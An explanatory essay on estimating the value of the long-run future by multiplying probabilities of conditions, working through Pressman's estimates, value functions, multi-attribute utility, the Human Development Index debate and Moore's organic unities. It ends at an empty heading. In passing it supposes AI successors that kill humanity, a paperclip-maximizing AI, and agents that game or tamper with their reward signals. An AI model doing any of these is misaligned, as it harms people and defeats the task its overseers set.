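# Multiplying probabilities to estimate whether a future keeps its value

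## The calculation and the ideas it uses

One way to estimate the probability that the long-run future will be worth having is to list the properties a good future needs, such as conscious beings or variety in what they do, give each a probability, and multiply. Two properties at 0.9 each give 0.81. Engineers use the same calculation for a machine that stops when any one of its parts breaks. For the machine, the product is correct if the parts break independently, and it is the number that matters if one broken part leaves the machine as useless as ten would. It is much less obvious that either assumption holds for a whole civilization.

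John David Pressman, a writer who also builds AI agents, published a short worked example on 17 November 2025 in "Varieties of Doom", a long essay on the discussion site LessWrong. Pressman complains that people who ask for the probability of "doom" from AI lump together morally different outcomes, so the essay sorts them into seven kinds. In one, machines kill humanity and then build a civilization of their own. In another, an AI turns everything it can reach into something worthless. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

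The difference matters to Pressman because it determines which of two imaginary buttons Pressman would press. The first pauses AI development for a long time, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends humanity's industrial age. The second continues development, with a 10% chance that AI successors kill everyone and settle the universe, producing a future worth 70% as much as the one humans would have made. Pressman would continue if the successors had values recognizably like ours, and would pause if they were paperclip makers. The choice therefore depends on how likely AI successors are to be the valuable kind, and the product is Pressman's estimate of that probability.

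### Six conditions and their product

Pressman's test for a valuable successor is whether the future contains "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". The test splits into six conditions, each a property that a future either has or lacks and that affects how good that future is.

Pressman gives consciousness 0.8. Pressman expects advanced AI to combine a neural network like a language model's with tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of actions. Pressman assumes almost nobody thinks the search procedure is conscious, so the chance of consciousness falls as the AI relies more on search. The existence of more than one mind gets 0.9, mainly because scaling up AI currently brings diminishing returns and almost nobody seems to expect one big AI instead of many working side by side. Pressman adds that slow communication between stars would presumably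 force even a single AI to divide eventually, though perhaps only into separated pieces of the same mind. Caring about each other gets 0.99, on the assumption that the successors want to have fun. Beings who enjoy games would want company, and would have to treat the other players well enough to keep them playing.

Wanting to have fun has no number of its own. Three narrower conditions stand in for it:

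- **Getting bored, 0.9.** Language models tend to fall into loops, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. A working agent needs some mechanism to break out, and Pressman regards boredom as roughly that mechanism acting over longer periods.
- **Avoiding wireheading, 0.8.** Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored food. Pressman's estimate rests on timing: agents that game their rewards are of little use, so developers run into the problem early and probably have to solve it before they can build a general-purpose agent at all.
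- **Active learning, 0.9.** This means continuing to seek out new things to learn. Pressman points out that several successful agent designs already include it, among them two that play Minecraft, and that humans do it too.

The multiplication then runs as follows.

| Condition | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 0.80 | 0.8000 |
| More than one mind | 0.90 | 0.7200 |
| Care about each other (given that they want fun) | 0.99 | 0.7128 |
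| Get bored | 0.90 | 0.6415 |
| Avoid wireheading | 0.80 | 0.5132 |
| Active learning | 0.90 | 0.4619 |

Pressman describes 0.4619 as basically a coin flip, then lowers it to about one third because the list is incomplete. The essay includes no calculation for this reduction, which amounts to multiplying by another 0.72, as if there were a 72% chance that everything missing from the list would also turn out well. Pressman still considered one third high enough to leave the choice of button unchanged.

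These numbers are Pressman's own rough estimates, as Pressman acknowledges. Five of the six are multiples of ten, which Pressman, referring to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, takes as a sign of crude estimation. Thinking harder about each one would probably improve them. Pressman advised taking the numbers "seriously but not literally". From here on, this report uses them to show how the arithmetic works, and a reader who would put consciousness at 0.3 can follow it just as well.

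### Where the list came from

Most of the list goes back to *Value is Fragile*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay argues that a future can lose nearly all its worth by losing just one of several things humans care about. Near the end, Yudkowsky briefly describes a civilization worth wanting. Its sentient beings have enjoyable, varied experiences that connect to something beyond a string of pleasant internal feelings, and they are "learning, discovering, freely choosing".

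The phrase about conscious beings who care about each other is more recent. Pressman attributes it to an interview Yudkowsky gave to Daniel Faggella, most likely *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, a January 2025 episode of The Trajectory, Faggella's series on what might come after humanity. The two social conditions, that there are several minds and that they care about one another, come from this phrase. The other conditions come from the 2009 list, with some changes.

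Yudkowsky's list includes enjoyable experiences, but none of Pressman's six numbers is the probability of enjoyment. Pressman asks whether AI successors would *want* to have fun, and answers by discussing boredom, wireheading and learning. The successors could want fun without having it. A civilization of miserable minds would pass all six tests if they were conscious, curious, easily bored and cared about each other. Perhaps the cut to one third covers this possibility, but Pressman does not mention it.

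The meaning of "wireheading" also varies a little. In the narrow sense, it means tampering with a reward signal. In the broader sense, which GreaterWrong's *Wireheading* describes, it means producing a counterfeit of what we value by maximizing a good feeling directly. Yudkowsky's worry in *Value is Fragile* is closer to the broad sense. He describes a mind that feels it has made a great discovery or helped a friend but has done neither. Pressman's 0.8 is mostly about the narrow sense, since he argues that developers will have to stop agents from cheating on their tasks. An AI that never cheats on its tasks could still fill the universe with pleasant illusions if that was its goal, so someone using the broad sense might want a different number.

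Pressman drew a seventh condition from the words "freely choosing": that the successors have the subjective experience of will. Pressman gave it a probability of 0.5 but left it out of the product. Pressman holds that our choices follow from physical causes whether or not we feel free, and that coercion is awful because it feels confining. A future could spare its inhabitants that feeling without giving them any particular belief about their own will, so Pressman did not treat the experience of will as necessary for a valuable future. This was also one of the conditions Pressman was least sure of, partly because AI companies train current models not to claim properties like consciousness, which may shape what the models believe about themselves.

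If Pressman had counted it, the product would have dropped from 0.4619 to 0.2309. The two figures differ because of a judgement about what a good future needs, not because of any fact about AI.

### Probabilities of conditions, alone and together

A probability in this kind of calculation is a degree of confidence, because there will be only one future and nobody can count how often futures turn out to contain conscious beings. It still helps to picture the confidence as a count. Suppose there are 100 equally likely possible futures, sorted by whether the beings in them are conscious and whether what those beings do is varied. The numbers below are invented.

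| | Varied | Repetitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Not conscious | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The **marginal probability** of a condition is its probability when nothing is assumed about the others. The marginal probabilities are the totals at the edges of the table, 0.80 for consciousness and 0.90 for variety.

The **joint probability** of several conditions is the probability that they all hold, or the probability that they all fail. Consciousness and variety both hold in 76 futures, so their joint probability of holding is 0.76. Both fail in six futures, so their joint probability of failing is 0.06.

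A **conditional probability** is the probability of one condition given that certain others hold or fail. Orloff and Bloom, in *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, introduce it as the answer to how extra information changes the probability of an event. If we learn that the beings are conscious, only the 80 futures in the top row remain possible. Of these, 76 are varied, so the conditional probability of variety given consciousness is 76/80, or 0.95. If we learn instead that the beings are not conscious, the probability of variety is 14/20, or 0.70. The order of the conditions matters, since the probability of consciousness given variety is 76/90, or about 0.84, not 0.95.

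In symbols, writing P(E | F) for the probability of E given F, Sheffield, in *Bayes’ formula and independence*, gives the definition as

P(E | F) = P(E and F) / P(F),

which rearranges to

P(E and F) = P(F) × P(E | F).

The rearranged version justifies multiplying the probabilities. In the table, it gives 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, which matches the count. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, which is too low because conscious futures in this example are more likely than the others to be varied.

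Conditions are **independent** when learning whether any of them hold doesn't change the probability of the rest. The shortcut works in this special case because joint probabilities equal the products of marginal ones. The two conditions in the table would be independent if 90% of conscious futures and 90% of unconscious futures had variety. Then 72 futures would meet both conditions and two would meet neither.

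Assuming independence is appealing because it requires few estimates. Six conditions, each of which can hold or fail, can combine in up to 64 ways. If the conditions are independent, six marginal probabilities determine the probability of every combination. Without independence, a full description could take as many as 63 separate numbers, and hardly anyone has opinions that detailed about the far future.

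In Pressman's list, the 0.99 for caring is explicitly conditional on wanting to have fun. The essay gives separate arguments for the other five probabilities and does not explain how each would change if one of the others failed, so it is natural to read them as marginal.

The **complement** of an outcome is everything else that could happen, and its probability is one minus the probability of the outcome. The complement of "both conditions hold" covers the other three cells of the table, which contain 4 + 14 + 6 = 24 futures, so its probability is 0.24. That is four times the probability that both fail. For Pressman's six conditions, the complement of 0.4619 is 0.5381, the probability that at least one condition fails. This includes civilizations that lack only active learning as well as those that lack all six, and Pressman computes a separate product for the case where everything is lost.

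### What each combination is worth

The table does not yet show how good any of the 100 futures is. Measuring that requires a **value function**, a rule that gives each possible future a number for how good it is. The scale is a convention, and it is convenient to let 1 stand for a future in which every condition holds and 0 for one with nothing of worth in it.

Here are two value functions for the invented table. A strict one gives 1 to futures that are both conscious and varied, and 0 to all others. A lenient one differs only in giving 0.5 to futures that meet exactly one of those conditions. People could reasonably disagree about which is nearer the truth, since many would object to the lenient function giving 0.5 to a universe of busy, inventive machines with no experiences, or to the strict one giving 0 to a conscious being who lives through the same happy afternoon forever.

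Probabilities and values come together in the **expected value**: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then add up the results. The strict function gives

0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.76.

The lenient function gives

0.76 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.85,

where 0.18 is the probability of having exactly one of the two conditions. The probabilities are the same in both lines, and the whole gap of 0.09 comes from the value assigned to the 18 mixed futures, in which one condition holds and the other fails.

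Under the strict function, the expected value equals the joint probability that both conditions hold, so a product of probabilities can look like a measure of how good the future will be. Someone who reads 0.4619 as "the future will keep about 46% of its value" is assuming, usually without saying so, that the other 63 combinations of Pressman's six conditions are all worth nothing. Reading it as the chance that all six conditions hold requires no assumption about value beyond the choice of which conditions to list.

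The product therefore mixes how likely each combination of conditions is with how good it would be. Evidence about how AI systems work bears on the likelihoods, but it cannot settle whether a repetitive but happy future is worth half as much as a varied one. Even a single estimate can mix the two. Pressman argues that working agents will "almost certainly" need something like boredom, but settles on 0.9 partly because we would not find some versions of boredom valuable, so the 0.9 combines a forecast with a value judgement.

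Pressman's essay also includes an estimate purely of value, that a successor civilization would be worth 70% as much as a human one. Pressman does not combine this with the one-third probability, but the two can be multiplied. If successors that fail the test are worth nothing, the expected value of handing the universe to AI successors is 1/3 × 0.7, or about 0.23 of a human-made future. If the failures are instead worth 0.2 on average, because many of them keep some of what matters, the expected value rises to about 0.37, even though the probabilities are unchanged.

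## Choosing a rule for what the loss of one condition costs

The 0.2 in that last calculation is a single average over the 63 ways AI successors could fail the test. To value each of them separately, people use a rule that generates the values from a few decisions. In Pressman's example, the rules below give expected values from 0.46 to 0.98 with the same six probabilities.

### Four rules for yes-or-no conditions

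Let xᵢ be 1 if condition i holds and 0 if it fails, and let pᵢ be the marginal probability that it holds. Each rule assigns a value of 1 to a future in which every condition holds and 0 to one in which none do.

Under the additive rule, each condition contributes a fixed share of the total value, wᵢ, and the shares sum to 1:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Expected value = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Under an additive rule with six equal shares, losing a condition removes a sixth of the full value, whatever else is missing. The lenient function in the 100-futures example was an additive rule with two shares of one half. For Pressman's six conditions, the expected value under equal shares is the average of the six estimates, 5.29/6, or about 0.88.

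That figure treats 0.99 as the marginal probability of caring, but Pressman's estimate assumes that the successors want to have fun. Pressman's three estimates for fun multiply to 0.648. If successors who don't want fun never care about each other, the marginal probability of caring would be 0.648 × 0.99, or about 0.64, and the average would fall to 0.82.

The conjunctive rule gives a future nothing unless every condition holds:

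V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Expected value = P(all n conditions hold)

This is the rule under which Pressman's 0.46 measures expected value, provided the conditions are independent.

A third possibility is to ask for enough conditions without caring which. An aircraft with four engines might fly on any three of them. The "at least k of n" rule is

V = 1 if at least k conditions hold, and 0 otherwise

Expected value = P(at least k conditions hold)

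Setting k equal to n gives the conjunctive rule. A smaller k requires adding the probabilities of several combinations. If the conditions are independent, the probability that exactly five of Pressman's six hold is the sum of six products, each of which multiplies all six estimates after replacing a different one with its complement. That sum is 0.39. Adding the 0.46 for all six gives 0.85 for at least five, and the same method gives 0.98 for at least four.

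Finally, one condition may be necessary for any of the others to matter. Many people would say this of consciousness, since it is hard to see why boredom or learning should count for anything in a machine that experiences nothing. If x₁ is consciousness and the shares of the other conditions sum to 1, then

V = x₁ × (w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Expected value = w₂P(1 and 2 both hold) + … + wₙP(1 and n both hold)

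With independence and equal shares, this is 0.8 × 4.49/5, or about 0.72. Under this formula, a future whose conscious beings lack all five other conditions has no value, which may seem harsh. If consciousness by itself counts for a sixth of the value, and each of the other five conditions adds a sixth when consciousness is present, the result rises only to 0.73.

| Rule | Probabilities it requires | Expected value |
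|---|---|---|
| At least four of six | How likely each number of conditions is | 0.98 |
| Additive, equal shares | The six marginal probabilities | 0.88 |
| At least five of six | How likely each number of conditions is | 0.85 |
| Consciousness necessary, other five averaged | The joint probability of consciousness with each of the others | 0.72 |
| Conjunctive | The joint probability of all six | 0.46 |

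All of these figures assume independence except the additive one, which doesn't need to. The four arrangements of the 100 invented futures below show this. Each has 80 conscious futures and 90 varied ones.

| Arrangement | Both | Conscious only | Varied only | Neither | Additive | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least overlap | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Independent | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
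| As in the original table | 76 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Most overlap | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Further down the table, more pairs of mixed futures become one future with both conditions and one with neither. Under the additive rule, each swap replaces two halves with a one and a zero, so the total stays the same. Under the conjunctive rule, it replaces two zeros with a one and a zero, so the total rises. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, however the terms are related. Someone who accepts the additive rule therefore has no reason to multiply the probabilities and can ignore whether the conditions are independent.

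When consciousness is necessary, it still matters whether conscious successors are more likely than others to get bored or to keep learning, but not whether the successors that get bored are also the ones that keep learning.

### Between adding and requiring everything

Few people's values fit any of these rules exactly. Someone might think that consciousness without variety has some value and variety without consciousness has a little, but that most of the value requires both. The standard way to handle such cases is multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

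An attribute is any property of an outcome that someone cares about, such as an airport's cost or noise. A yes-or-no condition is the simplest kind of attribute. A utility function is a value function that also describes choices under risk. The person prefers whichever of two gambles has the higher expected utility.

The theory rests on utility independence, which Keeney's 1971 paper *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced. An attribute is **utility independent** of the others if a person's preferences among gambles on it stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. For example, someone might prefer a safe salary to a gamble on a higher one, whether their commute is short or long. If the length of the commute doesn't affect any of their choices among gambles on salary, then salary is utility independent of commuting time. The definition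 extends to groups of attributes.

If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either additive or has the form

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁) × (1 + kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ)

Here U is the utility of the whole outcome, and uᵢ is the utility of attribute i on its own scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no condition, uᵢ equals xᵢ. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome in which attribute i is at its best and every other attribute is at its worst. The kᵢ determine the remaining constant, k, because U must equal 1 when every attribute is at its best.

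Keeney's 1974 paper *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives a set of assumptions that are enough to establish the result without the tedious work of checking every group. There are only as many assumptions as attributes. Each involves either a trade-off between two attributes or gambles on a single one, so a decision maker can reasonably judge whether it holds. Keeney applied the method to the development of Mexico City's airport, a problem with six attributes.

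A case with two conditions shows how the constants work. Suppose that either condition alone is worth 0.2, so k₁ = k₂ = 0.2. When both hold, U = 1, and the formula becomes

1 + k = (1 + 0.2k)²

which gives k = 15. With one condition, the right-hand side is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, so 1 + 15U = 4 and U = 0.2. With both, it is 4 × 4 = 16, so U = 1. Multiplying out the brackets makes the structure easier to see:

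U = 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.6x₁x₂

Each condition adds 0.2 by itself, and the two together add another 0.6. In the original table of 100 futures, the expected value is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.76, or about 0.80. This is between the 0.76 given by the conjunctive rule and the 0.85 given by the additive rule.

The sign of k shows how the conditions combine. If the constants kᵢ sum to 1, k is zero and the rule is additive. If they sum to less than 1, k is positive and the conditions are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If they sum to more than 1, k is negative and the conditions partly substitute for each other. For example, if two conditions are each worth 0.8 alone, k is −0.9375, and securing the second as well as the first adds only 0.2. The conjunctive rule is the limit as every kᵢ shrinks to zero and k grows without bound.

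Readers can easily misjudge how close a rule is to that limit. Suppose six conditions have equal constants, and a future that meets only one of them is worth 0.05 or 0.01. Both values seem close to "nothing without all six". The formula gives k of about 9.7 for 0.05 and about 123 for 0.01, with the following values for a future that meets some of the conditions. The probabilities come from Pressman's estimates and assume independence.

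| Conditions that hold | Probability | Additive | Each alone worth 0.05 | Each alone worth 0.01 | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 or fewer | 0.02 | 0.50 or less | 0.23 or less | 0.08 or less | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Even when a future that meets only one of the six conditions is worth a hundredth of the total, a future that lacks only one keeps 44% of the total. Futures that lack exactly one condition account for most of the difference between the rules' results, because Pressman's estimates make them so likely. The choice of rule for this list should therefore depend mainly on how much value those futures keep. The value of a future that meets only one condition hardly matters in itself, since such futures have almost no probability.

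### Independence of preferences and independence of facts

Utility independence and probabilistic independence both lead to multiplication, but neither implies the other. Utility independence is about what someone wants, while probabilistic independence is about which futures are likely. The two conditions in the original table of 100 futures are not probabilistically independent, but a person who studies that table could still rank gambles on variety in the same order whether or not the beings are conscious.

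Both kinds are needed for one convenient shortcut. If preferences fit the multiplicative form and the conditions are also probabilistically independent, the expected utility follows from the marginal probabilities alone:

1 + k × (expected U) = (1 + kk₁p₁) × … × (1 + kkₙpₙ)

For the two conditions worth 0.2 each, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the right-hand side is 3.4 × 3.7 = 12.58, so the expected utility is 11.58/15, or about 0.77. The original table gave 0.80 because its conditions tend to occur together. The shortcut would have understated the result there, even though the utility function was correct.

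Some reasonable rules also violate utility independence. One example is a rule that gives a future a value of 1 if at least two of three conditions hold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two options for the first two conditions. The first guarantees that exactly one of them holds, and the second is a coin flip between both and neither. If the third condition fails, the guaranteed option is worth 0 and the coin flip 0.5. If the third condition holds, the guaranteed option is worth 1 and the coin flip is still worth 0.5. Because the preference reverses, no choice of constants makes the multiplicative form fit this rule.

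A necessary condition causes a different problem. If consciousness is necessary and absent, every gamble on the other conditions is worth nothing, so the person has no preferences left to compare. A well-known example from medicine has the same structure. Health economists often measure treatments in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of a life by a number for its quality, so ten years at a quality of 0.7 count as seven. At a length of zero years, quality makes no difference. This property is called the zero-condition, and *The Zero-Condition* (Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, 1998) bases a simple proof on it. The proof covers people who live for some time in a constant state of health and who, for any given state of health, judge gambles on length of life by the average number of years. For these people, the zero-condition implies that utility is quality multiplied by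 length, so multiplication doesn't have to be a separate assumption.

Miyamoto and colleagues regard the zero-condition as impossible to violate, because zero years in good health and zero years in bad health are physically the same outcome. This reasoning does not apply to consciousness, because a galaxy of inventive but unconscious machines is physically different from a galaxy of unconscious machines repeating one motion. Saying that both are worth nothing is a moral judgement, which someone who admires the inventive machines can reject.

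The medical model also assigns negative quality to states of health worse than death, so living longer in such a state makes the outcome worse. Consciousness could work the same way. In a civilization of miserable minds, it would be better if nobody were conscious. The rule in which consciousness switches on an average of the other five conditions cannot express this, because the average never falls below zero. To allow for it, the part in brackets would need a term for suffering that can make it negative.

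### Asking about gambles

Decision analysts find the constants by asking people to choose between gambles. To find kᵢ, they offer a choice between two options:

- a future, for certain, in which condition i holds and all the others fail;
- a gamble with probability p of a future in which every condition holds, and otherwise one in which none do.

They adjust p until the person has no preference. The gamble's expected utility is p, so at that point kᵢ = p. In the example with two conditions, that would happen at p = 0.2.

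Another way to test whether the additive rule applies is to ask which of two coin flips someone prefers. The first leads to both conditions or neither. The second leads to exactly one, with the flip deciding which. Each condition has a 50% chance in both gambles, so the gambles differ only in whether the conditions occur together. Someone with additive values is indifferent between them. Someone who prefers "both or neither" has a positive k, as in the example above, where that gamble is worth 0.5 and the other only 0.2. Someone who prefers the guarantee of exactly one condition, perhaps because they mainly want to avoid a future with neither, has a negative k.

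To test utility independence, the analyst repeats a question about some conditions, holding the rest fixed in a different state each time. With yes-or-no conditions, a question about one condition at a time can only show whether having that condition is always an improvement. Gambles on two or more conditions, like the one that exposed "at least two of three", are more informative.

For a list like Pressman's, it also makes sense to ask directly about futures that miss only one condition. If a future is certain to meet every condition except active learning, what probability of meeting all six, with nothing of value otherwise, would be just as good? An answer of 0.8 is close to the additive rule with equal shares, while 0.4 is close to the case in which each condition alone is worth 0.01. Under the conjunctive rule, even a one-in-a-million chance of all six is better than the certainty of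 five, so anyone who disagrees with that doesn't hold the rule, even if multiplying the probabilities felt natural.

These questions assume that a person's choices follow expected utility. Pressman objects that classic utility theory can't represent boredom, such as when someone misses summer in winter and winter in summer. The objection applies if the outcomes are momentary states, because the value of summer then depends on what came before it. But in the questions above, each outcome is an entire future, and variety is one of its properties. Pressman mentions a similar solution, in which the outcome includes whatever circumstances the preference depends on.

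### From adding to multiplying: the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had to choose between adding and multiplying for its Human Development Index, which has combined each country's health, education and income into one score since 1990. UNDP converts each of the three into a number between 0 and 1. Until 2010 it took their ordinary average. That year it switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, and the results caused a public argument. A country's health is a matter of degree, not something it either has or lacks, but here too the choice of rule determines how far one good thing can make up for the lack of another.

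UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) explains the change. Under the ordinary average, a country could offset any loss in one dimension with an equal gain in another. UNDP considered this wrong because it defines human development as the freedom to live "long, healthy and creative lives", which requires all three. Its example compares scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with three scores of 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.5 in both cases. The geometric mean is 0.36 for the uneven scores and 0.5 for the even ones, so a country's overall score would rise if it moved from the first set to the second.

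UNDP has gone back to an ordinary average within education. In 2010 it had also introduced a geometric mean there, to combine the schooling that adults have had with the schooling that children can expect. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) justify the return by pointing to the many developing countries where adults have little schooling but nearly all children may soon attend school. In Benin, the scores are 0.213 for adults and 0.578 for children. Averaging them gives an education score of 0.396 and an overall index of 0.515. With a geometric mean within education as well, the overall index would be about 0.495.

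Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, accepted that the old index had allowed too much substitution between its components but argued that the new one implied indefensible trade-offs. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra annual income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in a country's score. The figure was about $9,000 in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe. A policy that shortened the average Zimbabwean life by a year would therefore have counted as progress if it raised annual income by 52 cents per person. The old index had also put a low value on life in poor countries, but the switch to the geometric mean reduced it much further.

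This happens because a product is most sensitive to its smallest factor. With UNDP's uneven scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, raising the lowest score by 0.1 adds 0.092 to the geometric mean, while raising the highest by 0.1 adds only 0.013. Either change would add 0.033 to an ordinary average. Zimbabwe's income was just above the level that UNDP treated as zero, so its income score was tiny, and gains in anything else had little effect. Ravallion calculated in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* that to catch up with the next country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years or an annual income of about $240 per person.

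These results depend on UNDP's choice of zero for income, which Ravallion thought was arguably too high. Choosing the zero for each condition of a good future also needs care. Under any rule that multiplies, treating a condition as absent when a little of it remains can wipe out the value of everything else.

Francisco Rodríguez, who led research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended the new formula in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the index measures people's capabilities and isn't a utility function, so its trade-offs shouldn't be read as the value of a life. In his view, the large differences between countries mean only that extra income adds little to capabilities where people are already rich. He also noted that the change had barely affected Africa's relative position. The continent's average score was 62.3% of the world's under the new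 formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that this defense was inconsistent. UNDP had abandoned the old formula because it disliked how easily one dimension could replace another, and that is a complaint about trade-offs. I think Ravallion is right.

Anyone who justifies a formula by some of its trade-offs also has to defend the others. Ravallion himself proposed an index devised by Satya Chakravarty, which generalizes the old additive formula and also limits substitution.

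Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices imply more sensible trade-offs than UNDP's index but rank countries less sensibly. Zambrano traced both problems to assumptions behind the formulas and showed how to build an index without them. UNDP still uses the geometric mean, according to its *Human Development Index (HDI)* page.

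## Whether a good future needs every component

*Value is Fragile* makes the best-known case for something like the conjunctive rule, under which a future that lacks any one condition is worth nothing. Yudkowsky argues by imagining minds that share almost all human values but lack one, and describing the futures they would create.

One of these minds lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds a single, highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time. Another values everything humans value except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure whether such a mind is possible, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be". His third example is the deluded mind described earlier, whose discoveries and good deeds are all imaginary.

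Yudkowsky's conclusion is narrower than the conjunctive rule. He writes that not every single blow would shatter all value, but that "more than one possible 'single blow' will do so". This commits him to at least two necessary conditions and leaves open how much value would be lost if any other condition failed.

Suppose his three examples correspond to consciousness, boredom and avoiding wireheading on Pressman's list. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58. As long as no future is worse than nothing, the expected value is then between 0.46 and 0.58. It is 0.46 if losing any of the other three conditions also destroys all value, and 0.58 if losing them destroys none.

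### Worthless, or worth much less

Yudkowsky doesn't try to prove in the essay that these losses are fatal. He writes that a full defense would rely on about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. His examples persuade only readers who share his reaction to them, and not everyone does. One commenter on Pressman's essay thought that a universe of trillions of identical beings, replaying the same perfect state of bliss, would at least be better than nothing. The commenter could imagine coming to prefer it to a galaxy of strange and varied beings.

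The objection that a future missing one component could still be better than nothing is weak. A future worth a thousandth of the best one is better than nothing, but counting it as zero introduces little error. The possible preference for identical beings is a much stronger objection, because anyone who held it would have no reason to include variety as a component.

Most people are probably somewhere in between, and their view depends on how they value repetition. If every replay is worth as much as the first, a universe full of replays could be worth an enormous amount. If each is worth half as much as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never reaches twice the value of the first, however many replays there are. That is practically zero compared with a varied civilization of the same size. Yudkowsky's verdict makes sense for someone who already thinks that repetition soon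 stops adding value, but the example gives others little reason to agree.

The commenter also changed Yudkowsky's example from one mind that repeats an experience to many beings who each have it. Someone could consistently think that a mind gains nothing from replaying an experience for the billionth time and that a billion happy people are far better than one, even if their lives are identical.

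The case for treating consciousness as necessary is stronger, because a future without it, unlike a repetitive one, has no one for whom things go well. But saying that such a future is worth nothing still goes further than saying it is worth much less, and the philosopher who did most to explain how parts can depend on each other for their value did not go that far.

### Organic unities

In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes "organic" when their value differs from that sum, and later philosophers call such wholes **organic unities**.

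Moore's example is the experience of seeing something beautiful. He thought that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, while the same object has "comparatively little value" if nobody is conscious of it. Being conscious of something dull may be worth very little too, so the great value belongs to the combination of consciousness and a beautiful object.

This supports Yudkowsky's view that components depend on each other, but it doesn't show that losing one leaves no value. A whole can be worth slightly more, vastly more, or less than the sum of its parts. In the earlier example, each of two conditions is worth 0.2 alone and both together are worth 1. That is an organic unity, even though a future with only one condition keeps a fifth of the value. The conjunctive rule is the extreme case, in which a future missing any component is worth nothing. Moore claimed only that an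 unseen beautiful object has little value, though he noted that people commonly think it has none.

Moore also distinguished between a part of something good and a means to it. A means is necessary only because of the laws of nature, so nothing of value would be missing if the same result came about in another way. A part belongs to the good thing itself, which can't exist without it. Yet a part may have no value of its own. Moore suggested that a living arm might be worthless apart from its body, even if much of the body's value depends on the arm.

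Suppose a civilization needs active learning, one of the conditions on Pressman's list, only to survive. Learning is then a means, so it should affect the estimated probabilities of the other conditions instead of having its own place in the value function. It belongs on the list only if a future without it would be worse even when everything else turned out equally well. Pressman's evidence about successful agent designs shows that learning is useful to agents. This can support the 0.9 estimate, but it can't show that learning is part of what makes a future good.

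### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether something matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that respect. In 1975 James Rachels compared a man who drowns his cousin with a man who finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men's conduct seems equally bad. Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, and so can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

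Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this style of argument assumes a factor makes the same difference in every case, as it would if the total were a sum of separate contributions. If factors combine in some other way, the same factor may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another.

The same mistake is easy to make with futures. The table shows how much variety adds to a future's value under four of the rules for two conditions.

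| Rule | Variety added to an unconscious future | Variety added to a conscious future |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each condition worth 0.2 alone | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Conjunctive | 0 | 1 |
| Either condition is enough | 1 | 0 |

A person with conjunctive values would conclude that variety is worthless if they looked only at unconscious futures, and that it is worth everything if they looked only at conscious ones. A single comparison shows how much variety matters in general only under the additive rule.

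All of Yudkowsky's examples remove one component from an otherwise complete set, so they don't show what boredom would add to a future that already lacks several other things. The conjunctive rule may not need examples of such futures, because if every future that lacks exactly one component is worth nothing, and further losses never make a future better, then no incomplete future is worth anything.

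But losing another component sometimes makes a future better, as when a civilization of miserable minds loses consciousness. Yudkowsky's examples also test only some of the conditions. None describes a future that lacks only company or mutual care, so treating those as necessary requires a separate argument.

### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

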